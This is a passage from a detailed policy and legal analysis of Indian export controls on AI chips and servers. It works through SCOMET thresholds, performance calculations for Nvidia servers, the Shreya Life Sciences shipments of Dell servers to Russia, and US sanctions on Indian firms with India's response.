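Since the formula is the same and India's threshold is higher, any chip that 7A302 covers is also above the American threshold. The American rule also covers some chips that 7A302 does not. The A100, the L40S and the RTX 4090 fall between 4,800 and 6,000, and the L4 falls in the gap that the density test leaves. The Pune reseller would need an American licence to send a server full of L40S chips to Moscow. It would not need an Indian licence under 7A402, though it might under the catch-all control.

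### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

The Indian notification describes the new list as "in line with multilateral export control regimes". That is probably true of many of the changes, but the 6,000 figure does not seem to come from any list the regimes have agreed on.

The EU's dual-use list of November 2025 has nearly the same two entries, numbered 3A501.a.16 and 4A507 (EU, 2025). They have the same threshold, formula and rule on dense arithmetic as India's, and the same mistaken example of 300 teraflops. According to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the EU reserves numbers in the 500s for emerging technologies that the multilateral regimes have not agreed to control, and the 2025 update was the first to include any such entries. An agreement on chips would normally be made in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and includes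 Russia.

Two governments are unlikely to have made the same arithmetical mistake independently. India's control took effect 23 days before the EU's, which entered into force on 15 November, but Indian officials could still have worked from the EU's text, because the European Commission adopts such updates about two months before publishing them. Both could also have used a draft that like-minded governments had shared. The mistake seems to have come from the United States, because 300 teraflops multiplied by 16 bits is exactly 4,800, the American threshold. Someone may have adapted an American example to the new figure and corrected only half of it.

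The United Kingdom used 6,000 earlier, in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, which it made in 2024. The British entry differs from the Indian one in several ways:

- It covers a chip only if the chip can also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- It names graphics processors, neural processors and other types as examples, and it includes analogue chips, while India's entry is limited to digital processing.
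- It defines bit length as the longest of any input or output, while India looks only at the numbers being multiplied. A chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits could therefore score twice as high in Britain.

The British entry of 2024 requires fast data exchange, as did the first American rule, of October 2022, which combined that requirement with a performance threshold of 4,800. Nvidia responded to the American rule with the H800, a version of the H100 for China that does the same arithmetic but exchanges data more slowly. The US dropped the requirement in 2023. The H800 seems to fall outside the British entry, but India's 7A302 covers it because India, like the EU, left the requirement out.

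Britain may since have done the same. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced changes to Britain's controls on advanced computing as part of its "wider international commitments". The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, and they were due to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

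At least 28 states besides India (the EU's 27 members and the United Kingdom) have used the figure of 6,000. It is unclear why they chose it over the American 4,800. One effect is to exempt the A100, a chip that was already five years old when the Indian control began. India remains outside the Western coalition that denies goods to Russia, but it has adopted a control on AI chips that Western governments drew up without Russia's agreement. India's version names no target country, though, and Indian officials decide on each sale.

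India's version is also narrower than the EU's in that none of the software entries in its Category 7 covers software for AI chips or servers. Those entries deal with chip-etching tools, the copying of chip layouts from microscope images, and quantum computing. The EU, by contrast, controls software specially designed for developing or producing computers with covered chips.

India does not appear to have changed either entry in 2026. But it revised the SCOMET list at least once every year from 2017 to 2024, according to the DGFT notification, and again in 2025. Exporters should therefore expect another revision and check the list in force on the day of shipment.

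### Licences and inspections

Exporters need an individual licence because none of the six general authorisations covers Category 7. The telecommunications entries in the DGFT list carry a note that a general authorisation applies to them, but 7A302 and 7A402 have no such note.

A server with eight H100s seems to fit both 7A402 and 8A403, the older Category 8 entry for computers. If 8A403 applied, a company might try to send the server to its own subsidiary in Russia under the general authorisation for transfers within a company. 7A402 should apply under the rule that the more specific heading takes priority, since it identifies the chips inside the machine. For one of the new chipmaking entries, the list explicitly gives the Category 7 heading priority over a similar one in Category 8. Adding the same statement for 7A402, which has none, would remove the doubt about which entry covers the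 server.

The stock-and-sale route seems to be open to AI servers, because JurisHour's *DGFT Revises Framework for Stock & Sale Authorization Of SCOMET Items* does not list Category 7 among the exclusions.

Listing may also affect companies that never export anything. The DGFT list of 2024, like the one before it, requires companies in India that make, process or use SCOMET items to get the DGFT's permission before agreeing to let foreign governments or other foreign parties carry out inspections or see records. Permission is not needed where a treaty or bilateral agreement already provides for the inspections. If the 2025 revision kept this rule, a data centre in Mumbai that uses H100 servers now needs Indian permission before it can promise an American supplier that inspectors may count them. Such promises are one of the more useful protections against diversion, and the Indian government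 would have a stronger basis for blocking them than it had before October 2025.

### The older rule for computers

Entry 8A403 covers digital computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops. APP measures how fast a whole computer can add and multiply numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientists need this precision for weather forecasts and for simulations of aircraft or nuclear explosions, where small rounding errors build up over many steps.

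The US Commerce Department introduced Adjusted Peak Performance on 24 April 2006, replacing an older measure called Composite Theoretical Performance, according to BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). India's 2023 list still defined the older measure in its glossary.

The threshold in the DGFT list of 2023 was 70, the same as now. That edition took full effect on 28 September 2023 and remained in force until the next one replaced it on 2 October 2024. It therefore applied from April to August 2024, the months of the server shipments from Mumbai to Russia. The formula is:

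APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is each processor's peak 64-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second, and W is a weighting of 0.9 for "vector processors" and 0.3 for all others. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic counts as zero.

For a server with eight H100s, in the fast version that manufacturers mount together on one board, the calculation has three steps.

1. **Find the speed of one chip.** Nvidia gives two 64-bit figures for the H100. Its ordinary circuits reach 34 teraflops, and its tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying whole grids of numbers, reach 67. The rule asks for the highest speed theoretically possible, so R should be 67.
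2. **Add up the chips.** Eight chips give 8 × 67 = 536 teraflops.
3. **Apply the weighting.** At 0.3, the APP is 536 × 0.3 = 160.8. At 0.9, it is 536 × 0.9 = 482.4.

Both results are well above 70. Even if an exporter used the lower speed of 34 teraflops, the total would be 272 teraflops, and the APP would be 81.6 at the lower weighting and 244.8 at the higher. The server's ordinary processors would raise the APP slightly.

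The lower weighting is probably correct. The list defines a vector processor as having, among other things, at least eight registers (small stores inside the processor) that each hold at least 64 numbers. Nvidia's chips carry out each instruction on groups of 32 numbers, which suggests that they are not vector processors under this definition. The choice of weighting makes no difference for the H100 server.

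### Whether eight chips count as one computer

The result depends on adding the eight chips together. A single H100 has an APP of 20.1 at the lower weighting and 60.3 at the higher, so the server would not have needed a licence under 8A403 if the rule had treated each chip as a separate computer.

Under the notes to the formula, exporters must add up processors that work simultaneously, share memory, and belong to a combination designed to increase performance in this way. They must exclude processors connected through a local network, shared input and output connections, or any link operated by software. Processors count as sharing memory if any processor can reach any memory location in the system "without the involvement of any software mechanism".

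In the usual eight-chip H100 server, Nvidia's high-speed links and switches connect the chips, and each chip can read and write the others' memory directly. Manufacturers sell the server to run one task across all eight chips. The rule seems intended for exactly this kind of machine. An exporter could object that software has to set up the access before a program can use it. This objection looks weak, because the hardware still moves the data, and software has to set up nearly everything in a modern computer. An exporter could also object that the chips reach the server's main memory through an ordinary input and output connection. This objection is better, since the test refers to "any memory location in the system", but accepting it would make the rule useless for most machines with accelerator chips, including many supercomputers.

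So an exporter most likely needed a SCOMET licence for an eight-H100 server of this type in 2024, more than a year before Category 7 took effect. This is less certain for servers that use the slower plug-in version of the H100, because Nvidia's direct links connect those cards only in pairs, and a pair scores about 31 at the lower weighting. If the server's other connections do not count, it could stay below 70.

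The older rule also covers electronic assemblies that bring a computer above the limit, so the eight-chip board would need a licence even without the rest of the server. But a hundred servers on a local network count as a hundred separate computers, each with its own APP.

The 2023 list also covers "neural computers", which it defines as devices whose hardware can itself adjust the connections between many small computing elements. An ordinary AI chip does not fit this definition well, because it stores those connections as numbers in memory and changes them through software. Another entry covers computers that use strong encryption, but it exempts general-purpose servers if they use only published or commercial encryption standards and the encryption either is built into a qualifying processor or operating system or serves only to administer the machine. Many commercial servers would probably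 qualify for the exemption, but an exporter would have to check each model's security functions.

### Servers that one or both rules miss

AI developers have moved to increasingly short numbers, because neural networks tolerate rounding errors and chips can process short numbers faster. Chip designers have adapted, in some cases by removing most of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. The table shows the effect on servers with eight Nvidia chips, assuming the chips are counted together.

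| Chips in server | Combined 64-bit speed (teraflops) | APP at 0.3 | APP at 0.9 | Covered by 8A403 | Covered by 7A402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | No | No |
| A100 | 156 | 46.8 | 140.4 | Only at 0.9 | No |
| H100 | 536 | 160.8 | 482.4 | Yes | Yes |
| B300 | about 10 | 3 | 9 | No | Yes |

The B300, which Nvidia released in 2025, has a TPP of at least 36,000 per chip, more than twice the H100's. Yet a server with eight B300s scores at most 9 under the older rule, far below the H100 server. The strongest practical argument for the 2025 change is that, without Category 7, India would have required a licence for the H100 server but not for the newer, more powerful B300 server.

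The A100 server is the hardest to classify. Its chips fall below the 6,000 threshold, so 7A402 does not apply. Whether 8A403 applies depends on which weighting is used, a choice that made no difference for the H100. The lower weighting is probably right, and if so, a trader can send an eight-A100 server from India to Russia without a SCOMET licence unless the catch-all control applies. The United States has controlled the A100 since October 2022.

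## The Nvidia servers sent from Mumbai to Russia

The best-documented case of AI servers passing through India to a country that the United States would not supply involves Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai-based maker of generic medicines. Between April and August 2024 it exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia, most or all of them fitted with advanced AI chips. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) reported the trade for Bloomberg in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* and put its value at $300 million.

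The reporters wrote that Shreya had been exporting technology to Russia "perfectly legally" since September 2022, and other outlets repeated the claim. India does not apply Western sanctions on Russia, but its own control list already covered powerful computers in 2024 and probably covered these servers. Nobody has said publicly whether Shreya had a licence.

### The shipments and the buyers

The servers were all Dell PowerEdge XE9680s, then among the company's most advanced models. Each holds eight AI chips, made by either Nvidia or AMD. Bloomberg found technical specifications for 998 of the 1,111 servers, and all 998 had Nvidia H100s, for a total of 7,984 chips. If the other 113 servers also held eight chips each, the total was 8,888.

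Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s, roughly twice as many chips as the Russian buyers obtained in five months. The buyers could use their chips for a comparable task only if someone installed them in one place with a very fast network, and there is no public evidence of where the servers went after they reached Russia.

The buyers were two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd and I.S LLC. They paid an average of $260,000 per server, according to the investigation in The Edge Malaysia. Main Chain registered in January 2023, about fifteen months before the large shipments began. Its general director had previously run a tourism agency and a tour operator, both of which went into liquidation. Main Chain describes itself on its website as an importer and wholesaler of computer equipment.

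Shreya's first recorded technology sale to Russia, in September 2022, was much smaller. It sold $755,333 of computer hardware to a trading company called Lanprint. Shreya also supplied a company called Silkway. It stopped dealing with both about two months before the United States sanctioned them in September 2023, and began selling to Main Chain. Bloomberg did not report why. Shreya may have expected the sanctions or just found a better customer.

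Servers soon brought Shreya far more revenue from Russia than medicines, its original business there. The company sold $22 million of medicines to Russia between January 2022 and August 2024, or about $0.7 million a month, while the servers brought in about $60 million a month.

Shreya also had a large Russian debt. In the financial year 2022–23 it had borrowings of 7.6 billion rupees, 85 percent of them from Promsvyazbank, a state bank that has been the main funder of Russia's defence industry since 2018. The loans date from 2011 to 2013, long before the server trade, and the bank seems to have repeatedly let Shreya postpone repayment. The debt gave Shreya a plausible reason to look for new income in Russia, but it does not show that the bank arranged or financed the server sales.

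A second Indian company, Hayers Infotech, also sold technology to Main Chain. It has the same registered address as Shreya, and the reporters saw its nameplate on the top floor of Shreya's offices. Together the two companies exported $434 million of high-tech goods to Russia after February 2022, including the $300 million of servers. Bloomberg did not say whether any of Hayers' goods were AI servers.

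### What the trade records show

Bloomberg used data compiled by two trade-tracking firms, ImportGenius and NBD. Such firms collect the details that companies declare when goods cross a border, including the seller, buyer, product and value. The exports to Russia were visible in the data because somebody had declared the servers under their real model name.

Shipping documents for at least 834 of the servers bound for Russia listed Malaysia as the country of origin. In Indian import data, the reporters found 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from Malaysia between March and August 2024. These imports began a month before the large exports did. According to the documents, a Dell subsidiary in India ordered the imported servers, and the Singapore branch of another Dell subsidiary supplied them.

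The model, origin and dates all fit, so Shreya's servers very likely came into India through Dell's normal supply chain. If all 1,111 were among the 1,407 XE9680s that India imported from Malaysia in those months, nearly four in five of those imports went on to Russia. That share is an upper estimate, because the documents do not give a Malaysian origin for 277 of the exported servers, and some of the others may have entered India before March. The remaining imports, at least 296 servers, may have gone to Indian customers.

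To prove the link for any one server, an investigator would need to match its serial number in both sets of documents, and Bloomberg did not report doing so. The import documents name Dell's Indian subsidiary and the export documents name Shreya, but it is not publicly known who sold the servers to Shreya. It could have been one reseller or several, and blame depends largely on who they were and whether they knew where the servers were going.

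It is also unclear who uses the servers in Russia. Main Chain and I.S, the named importers, are traders, so they probably don't use the servers themselves. When the United States sanctioned Main Chain, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) described it as offering "turnkey import" services, which suggests that it buys for others. The final users could be banks, internet companies, universities or weapons designers.

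The Treasury wrote that the shipments included technology "that Russia seeks to procure for its weapons programs". That phrase describes the type of goods, and neither the Treasury nor Bloomberg named any weapons programme as having received these particular servers.

The two also differ on the shipments' value. The Treasury referred to hundreds of shipments since 2023 worth "tens of millions of dollars", far below Bloomberg's $300 million for five months of 2024. Bloomberg's total fits its other figures, since 1,111 servers at $260,000 each come to about $289 million. The Treasury did not explain its figure. It may have counted only shipments it could document to its own standard, or stopped counting before the summer.

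### What the companies and governments said

Dell told Bloomberg that it stopped selling and supporting products in Russia in February 2022. It said it requires distributors and resellers to follow export controls, and ends its relationship with them if necessary. Nvidia and AMD said they work with partners to make sure sales comply fully with export controls, and act on any violations they find. None of the three explained how the servers reached Shreya, and there is no public finding that any of them knew.

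Shreya did not answer repeated requests for comment, and nobody was available either time reporters visited its office. Main Chain, the Malaysian trade ministry and the Malaysian prime minister's office also did not reply.

India's trade ministry did not respond, and its foreign ministry declined to comment. A senior official, speaking anonymously, said that India's exports of dual-use goods complied fully with its laws and its non-proliferation obligations. Other people familiar with the government's position said that it had already looked into American complaints about some Indian companies, had taken action where needed and considered the matter closed. They added that Shreya had not been on the American list of companies. If so, the Indian review probably did not cover the largest known shipment of AI servers.

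### The case under American law

American export regulations still apply to the servers despite their Malaysian origin, because they seem to meet all three conditions of the foreign direct product rule for Russia. Nvidia designed the chips and Dell designed the servers, the H100 is far above the American threshold, and Shreya knew the destination because it was shipping to Russian buyers. Shreya therefore almost certainly needed a licence from BIS.

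BIS is very unlikely to have granted a licence, though it does not normally publish individual licences. Whether Dell or a reseller in India broke American export law would depend on what it knew. Under that law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a reseller could not protect itself just by choosing not to ask.

BIS can penalise a foreign company for an unlicensed re-export, and the Treasury can sanction one without proving that it broke any law. GZERO Media understated this reach when it described the United States' recourse as unclear unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly sold to middlemen, because India is not bound by American sanctions.

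The Treasury sanctioned Shreya and Main Chain on 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg published its investigation, for "operating or having operated in the technology sector" of the Russian economy. Sanctions on that ground do not require a breach of export rules. In its notice, the Treasury does not accuse Shreya of shipping without a BIS licence, although the title refers to sanctions evaders. It describes the goods as "U.S.-trademarked", but BIS does not claim control over foreign-made products on the basis of a trademark.

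The notice also says that Shreya had supplied "U.S.-designated" companies, meaning Lanprint and Silkway. Both were under sanctions by the time the Treasury wrote the notice, but according to Bloomberg's dates, Shreya had stopped selling to them before the sanctions began. Main Chain was not under American sanctions during the 2024 shipments. So Shreya probably broke American re-export law, but whether it dealt with a sanctioned buyer is much less clear.

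### The case under Indian law

Press reports that call the trade legal mostly rely on India's refusal to join the sanctions. TechSpot stated that the servers "were legally exported under India's trade regulations", while The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* reported only that India considers the exports legal. Neither discussed the SCOMET list. Customs data can show that a company declared its goods openly, but an open declaration does not prove that the company had a licence to export them.

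The older computer rule, in force throughout those months, set a limit of 70 on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). A server with eight H100s has more than twice that if the eight chips count as one computer, as they probably do in the XE9680, where they are mounted together on one board. Shreya therefore most likely needed an Indian licence for each of the 998 servers with known specifications.

Whether the other 113 servers needed a licence depends on which chips they held. Eight of AMD's MI300X chips would score about 392 at the lower weighting, well above the limit. Dell also offered the model with Nvidia's older A100, and that version probably needed no licence.

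The general authorisations do not seem to offer a way round this, since nothing public suggests that Main Chain or I.S belonged to Shreya's corporate group.

The DGFT may have granted an ordinary licence, if the government decided that the trade suited its foreign policy. The official licensing totals are large enough to include the servers, since $300 million would be about 11 percent of the SCOMET exports India licensed in 2024.

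But the Inter-Ministerial Working Group would have had to approve a drug company's application to send more than a thousand AI servers to two trading companies, at least one of them very new. That isn't impossible, but it would suggest the checks were poor.

Shreya or an official may instead have treated each chip as a separate computer and concluded that no licence was needed. That reading is hard to reconcile with the notes to the list, but the DGFT has apparently never published a ruling on a server of this kind, and an exporter could have made the argument in good faith.

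The remaining possibility is that Shreya needed a licence and did not have one, and that nobody stopped the shipments. This could have happened without any false declaration, because the servers travelled under customs code 847150, which covers processing units for computers in general. A customs officer would see the same code for an H100 server as for an ordinary office server. The SCOMET list is based on technical performance, which an officer would have to look up or calculate. No Indian authority has alleged that this happened, but if it did, Shreya broke Indian law and could be fined up to five times the value of the goods, or about $1.5 billion.

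On 2 November 2024, three days after the American sanctions, India's foreign ministry said its "understanding" was that the transactions and the sanctioned companies were "not in violation of Indian laws", The Wire reported. On 20 December, the junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh told the lower house of Parliament that Indian officials had repeated this to a visiting American delegation, according to Conventus Law's *US-India Discussion On Sanctions*. The officials also cited the SCOMET system and said the companies had not violated the multilateral export control regimes.

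These statements deserve some weight, because the government should know whether it issued a licence. But they covered 19 Indian companies, whose products ranged from roller bearings to AI servers, and gave no reasons specific to any of them. Three days is also a short time to classify the goods of all 19. Neither statement mentions a licence for Shreya, which would have been the simplest defence of the company if one existed.

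In the November statement, which ThePrint quoted at greater length, the ministry also said it was working to "sensitise" Indian companies to the export control rules that applied to them. This could mean that officials thought some exporters did not understand the rules, though the ministry may have been referring mainly to foreign rules.

Even if the servers were below the APP limit, the catch-all control could have applied if Shreya had reason to believe there was a risk of military use. The American officials who visited in December said they would treat any export to Russia of goods on a list of 50 high-priority items as support for the war, even if the buyer was a civilian. Indian law contains no such presumption, so an exporter selling to a wholesaler would have a better defence in India than in the United States if it said it did not know who the final user was.

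The DGFT could settle most of this by disclosing whether it received an application. If it did, the file should include an end-user certificate naming the Russian user, which would also help establish who the servers were for. Without such a disclosure, one can fairly say that India did not forbid trade with Russia and that its government saw no violation, but not that Shreya's exports were legal.

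### Later developments

Penalties since 2024 have come from abroad. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* still included Shreya at the end of December 2025. The United Kingdom froze the assets of Hayers Infotech in September 2025, according to Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *UK Sanctions Regime Expansion* (2025). No Indian investigation, Indian penalty or American criminal charge over the servers seems to have become public.

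In November 2024, American prosecutors indicted an Indian national for allegedly conspiring to send controlled aviation components to prohibited users in Russia, according to Clifford Chance's *Red Flags and Blacklists* (2025). The case did not involve chips, but it shows that a re-export from India can lead to prosecution as well as sanctions.

Both countries the servers passed through have since changed their rules. Malaysia's trade ministry said in 2025, while looking into a different case, that Nvidia's AI chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act, according to Human Resources Online's *MITI Malaysia clamps down on export control violations and illicit trade activities*. So Malaysia had no specific control on AI chips when the servers left for India in 2024.

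In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring anyone exporting American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, to have a permit and give the authorities at least 30 days' notice, as Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) reported. Malaysia did this under its own catch-all power, without adding the chips to its control list. Malaysian officials would now learn of a shipment like the one to Dell's Indian subsidiary before it left, although they would still see India as the destination.

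India introduced its chip control in October 2025. An exporter in Shreya's position can no longer escape the controls by arguing that the eight chips should count separately, but customs officers may still fail to recognise the server.

Bloomberg's data on Shreya ended in August 2024, and no later shipments of AI servers by Shreya or Hayers seem to have come to light. No other Indian company is known to have sent such servers to Russia. The Treasury sanctioned more than a dozen other Indian firms on the same day as Shreya, but it mentioned AI servers only in Shreya's entry. It described the other firms' goods as microelectronics, machine tools, bearings and similar items.

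There also appears to be no documented case of AI chips reaching China through India. Journalists reported other routes in November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relayed a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. That month, Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* (2026) covered a Bloomberg report that a Chinese company had allegedly obtained restricted chips for a data centre in Shanghai.

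The lack of an Indian case is only weak evidence that nothing of the kind has happened. Reporters found Shreya's servers because the company shipped them to Russia openly, under the manufacturer's model name. A trader hiding a shipment to China would be unlikely to leave such a clear record.

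## Western sanctions on Indian firms and India's response

The United States sanctioned 19 Indian companies, including Shreya, on 30 October 2024. India's foreign ministry replied that, as far as it understood, none had broken Indian law. India enforces only UN Security Council sanctions, so the two governments were judging the same sales by different rules. In July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned an oil refinery in Gujarat, India repeated that it "does not subscribe to any unilateral sanction measures", The Wire reported.

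Foreign sanctions can change what Indian companies do even though no Indian official enforces them. A sanctioned company can lose its bank, its suppliers and its access to American goods, even if India considers it innocent. It is much harder to establish how often sanctions change what companies do.

### Why India applies only UN sanctions

India's legal basis for enforcing UN sanctions is the United Nations (Security Council) Act 1947. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can call on member states to apply measures short of armed force, such as trade bans. The Act then lets the central government issue any order it needs to carry them out, including orders that apply outside India or punish offenders. US or EU sanctions alone do not trigger this power.

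But the Act does not stop the government from restricting trade with Russia for its own reasons. Under the 1992 Act on foreign trade, it could ban sales of AI servers to Russia without going back to Parliament. India's refusal to join the sanctions is a political choice that a government could reverse.

One reason for the choice is strategic autonomy, the freedom to deal with rival powers on India's own terms. India belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, but also to the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization with Russia and China. The country-neutral export control regimes suit this policy, but American aims keep changing. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, spoke of controlling a "narrow slice of technology", and Bhandari argues that the slice has grown steadily since. If India promised to follow American controls,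 it would not know what it would later have to restrict.

Indian exporters would also lose the Russian market if India joined the sanctions. Russia supplied 36 percent of India's arms imports in 2019–23, down from 76 percent in 2009–13, and India presumably still needs Russian parts for the weapons it bought earlier. India has never explicitly condemned the invasion of Ukraine and has abstained on UN resolutions criticising it, according to The Wire's *US accused entities don’t violate India law*. India has also faced unilateral US sanctions itself, after its nuclear tests in 1998.

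The most serious objection to this policy is that Russia can veto any Security Council resolution against itself, so a government that waits for the Council will never restrict trade with Russia, whatever Russia does. The policy therefore favours permanent members over countries such as North Korea, which the Council has sanctioned.

India also does not strictly follow multilateral, country-neutral rules. Its chip threshold of 6,000 seems to come from Western governments rather than a multilateral regime, and its general authorisations apply only to countries it has approved. On 7 September 2024, according to India Seatrade News' *India eases export rules for Dual-Use Technology to 41 countries*, the DGFT eased transfers of 36 items from Indian parent companies to their subsidiaries in 41 approved countries, including Russia. The authorisation now covers towed hydrophone arrays, which can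 detect submarines, and technology for gas turbine engines. The easing came less than eight weeks before the American sanctions, and Shreya had sent servers to Russia as recently as August.

The DGFT probably did not mean to favour Russia, since its list covers the 41 other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Ukraine. Still, it published the list in the third year of the war and could have left Russia out. An Indian company would apparently keep the right to use the authorisation even if the United States sanctioned its Russian subsidiary.

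India usually responds that Western criticism reflects double standards, especially over energy. This argument has some merit, since the EU still imported Russian metal ores worth €60 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*. But the argument is weaker for AI servers, because Western governments do not let their own companies sell them to Russia.

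### What Indian officials can refuse

If a reseller in Pune wants to send office laptops to a Moscow haulage company that is on the American and European sanctions lists but not on any UN list, an Indian customs officer has no ground to stop the shipment, because the sale breaks no Indian law.

An Indian customs officer can stop an eight-H100 server that has no SCOMET licence, but would have to do so for any buyer, including a hospital in Zurich. The officer can also act on a false declaration if a reseller lies about the goods or the buyer. The officer could stop a shipment of laptops to a haulage company if the UN Security Council had frozen the company's assets and India had given effect to the decision.

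The Inter-Ministerial Working Group has more freedom because its licensing criteria are broad. Members could treat an American sanctions notice as information about the buyer. If the US Treasury alleged that the haulage company bought parts for a missile factory, the group could ask the Indian embassy in Moscow to look into it, and refuse the licence if the buyer did not give a satisfactory answer. It could also decide that the allegation was weak and approve the sale.

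For unlisted goods, the foreign notices may matter more than either government has acknowledged, because they can give an exporter the "reason to believe" that triggers India's catch-all control. VOA reported that the US State Department sanctioned Indian companies in October 2024, including Futrevo, which the department accused of involvement in supplying high-priority items to the Russian manufacturer of Orlan drones. The Russian military uses these drones in Ukraine.

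If the accusation is right and Futrevo had reason to believe that its parts would go into military drones, it probably needed an Indian licence, regardless of American sanctions. Futrevo may have had a licence, or may not have known where the parts were going. Either way, the DGFT could now use Indian law alone to tell other exporters in writing to apply for a licence before selling to that manufacturer.

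### The American sanctions of October 2024

The U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned 275 people and entities in 17 jurisdictions, including 15 Indian companies. On the same day, the State Department sanctioned another four Indian companies and two Indian directors of one of those four. Press and law-firm counts of 15, 19 and 21 differ mainly in whether they include the State Department's companies and the two directors.

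The table shows what the Treasury alleged about each of the 15 companies it sanctioned. The last column lists any party already under American sanctions that the Treasury linked to the company.

| Company | Sector | Alleged trade with Russia | Sanctioned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abhar Technologies and Services | Technology | Integrated circuits | Prius Electronics |
| Denvas Services | Technology | Microelectronics, switches and fuses | None |
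| Emsystech | Technology | Over 800 shipments, including integrated circuits | Basis Trade Proso |
| Innovio Ventures | Technology | At least $4.9 million of electronics, including drones | Testkomplekt |
| KDG Engineering | Technology | Over 1,500 shipments, including data transmission equipment | None |
| Pointer Electronics | Technology | Over 100 shipments, including integrated circuits | None |
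| RRG Engineering Technologies | Technology | Over 100 shipments of microelectronics | Arteks |
| Shaurya Aeronautics | Technology | Radar and radio navigation equipment | None |
| Shreya Life Sciences | Technology | Hundreds of shipments, including AI servers | Silkway, Lanprint |
| Galaxy Bearings, Orbit Fintrade | Manufacturing | Roller bearings | A subsidiary of Tek Kom Manufacturing |
| Khushbu Honing | Manufacturing | At least five shipments of machine tools and accessories | Unimatik, AK Microtech |
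| Lokesh Machines | Manufacturing | Dozens of shipments of machine tools | Dmitrii Alikhanov and his company |
| Sharpline Automation | Manufacturing | Lathes, drilling machines and parts | None |
| Shreegee Impex | Manufacturing | Hundreds of items, including aviation-related parts | Kamaz |

The Treasury sanctioned all 15 companies, including Shreya, under Executive Order 14024 on the ground that they had operated in a sector of the Russian economy. It did not have to show that the goods were American or that the Russian military received anything. In five cases, it did not name a sanctioned party.

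The cases differ a good deal in strength. The Treasury described Denvas as managed by several Russians involved in defence procurement schemes, and alleged that Russia had used it to obtain American microelectronics for advanced weapons. Its case against Sharpline consists of little more than a list of machine tools. The case against Lokesh falls in between. Lokesh advertised its exports to Russia and exhibited at Russian trade fairs in 2024, as a company would if it thought the trade was ordinary. But the Treasury also alleged that Lokesh employees worked with a Russian defence procurement agent to import Italian machine tools and continued after the United States had sanctioned him, which is much harder to explain as ordinary trade.

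The four companies the State Department sanctioned were smaller suppliers, except perhaps Ascend Aviation. The department alleged that Ascend made more than 700 shipments to Russian companies between March 2023 and March 2024, including US-origin aircraft components. According to The Tribune, the department put Futrevo's supplies at more than $1.4 million, TSMD Global's at $430,000 or more, and Mask Trans's at more than $300,000. Scroll.in reported in *US sanctions four Indian firms for allegedly supplying equipment to Russian companies* that Mask Trans's goods included aviation components for the Russian company S7 Engineering.

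Indian traders cannot assume that the United States will overlook smaller orders. On the same day, the State Department sanctioned a Turkish logistics company that had shipped about $96,000 of sensitive goods, according to notes on the department's *New Measures Targeting Third-Country Enablers Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base* (2024).

The Treasury tried to spare Shreya's original pharmaceutical business. OFAC (2024) issued guidance on the day of the sanctions confirming that Americans could keep trading in medicines with Shreya and its subsidiaries under an existing general licence, and that foreigners who did so would generally face no sanctions risk.

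An American official told Reuters that the sanctions were meant to send India a message. The official said Washington had been "very direct and blunt" with New Delhi and would act against Indian companies if talks made no progress. BW Businessworld's *How US Sanctions Against Russia Affect Indian Businesses* mentions two earlier US actions against Indian companies, Si2 Microsystems in November 2023 and Crynofist Aviation in February 2024, both over American goods sent to Russia.

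U.S. pressure on Indian firms has continued under the Trump administration, though not always over Russia. In September 2025 BIS added a handful of companies from India, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Taiwan and Singapore to its Entity List, along with 23 from China, Kharon reported. Those listings concerned China's military and trade to Iran as well as diversion to Russia. The U.S. State Department's *United States Implements Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) describes sanctions on networks that supply Iran's military and trade in its oil products, and India was among the countries involved.

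### The Common High Priority List and the trade figures

Many of the goods in these cases are on the Common High Priority List, which BIS drew up with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. Its 50 entries, each identified by customs code, cover goods that Russia's military industry particularly wants. The top tier consists of integrated circuits, because Russia needs them for precision-guided weapons. Lower tiers include other electronic components and machine tools.

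India's chip control depends on how powerful a chip is, while the high-priority list goes by type of product. The list includes 8471.50, the broad customs code that Shreya's servers were shipped under. A server with eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips probably needs no SCOMET licence, but it is still a high-priority item. The warning that American officials gave in India in December 2024 about these goods therefore also covered sales that Indian law does not restrict.

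The list has no legal force in India. Even in the United States it is mainly a guide for companies and investigators, and the prohibitions come from the export rules and sanctions.

In October 2024 the State Department named India as one of the places where companies continued to sell these goods to Russia, along with China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Figures for how much they sold are scarce, and the clearest for India is still the roughly 500-fold rise in machine-tool exports in the financial year 2023–24. That year ended seven months before the October sanctions, so the figure cannot show whether the sanctions worked.

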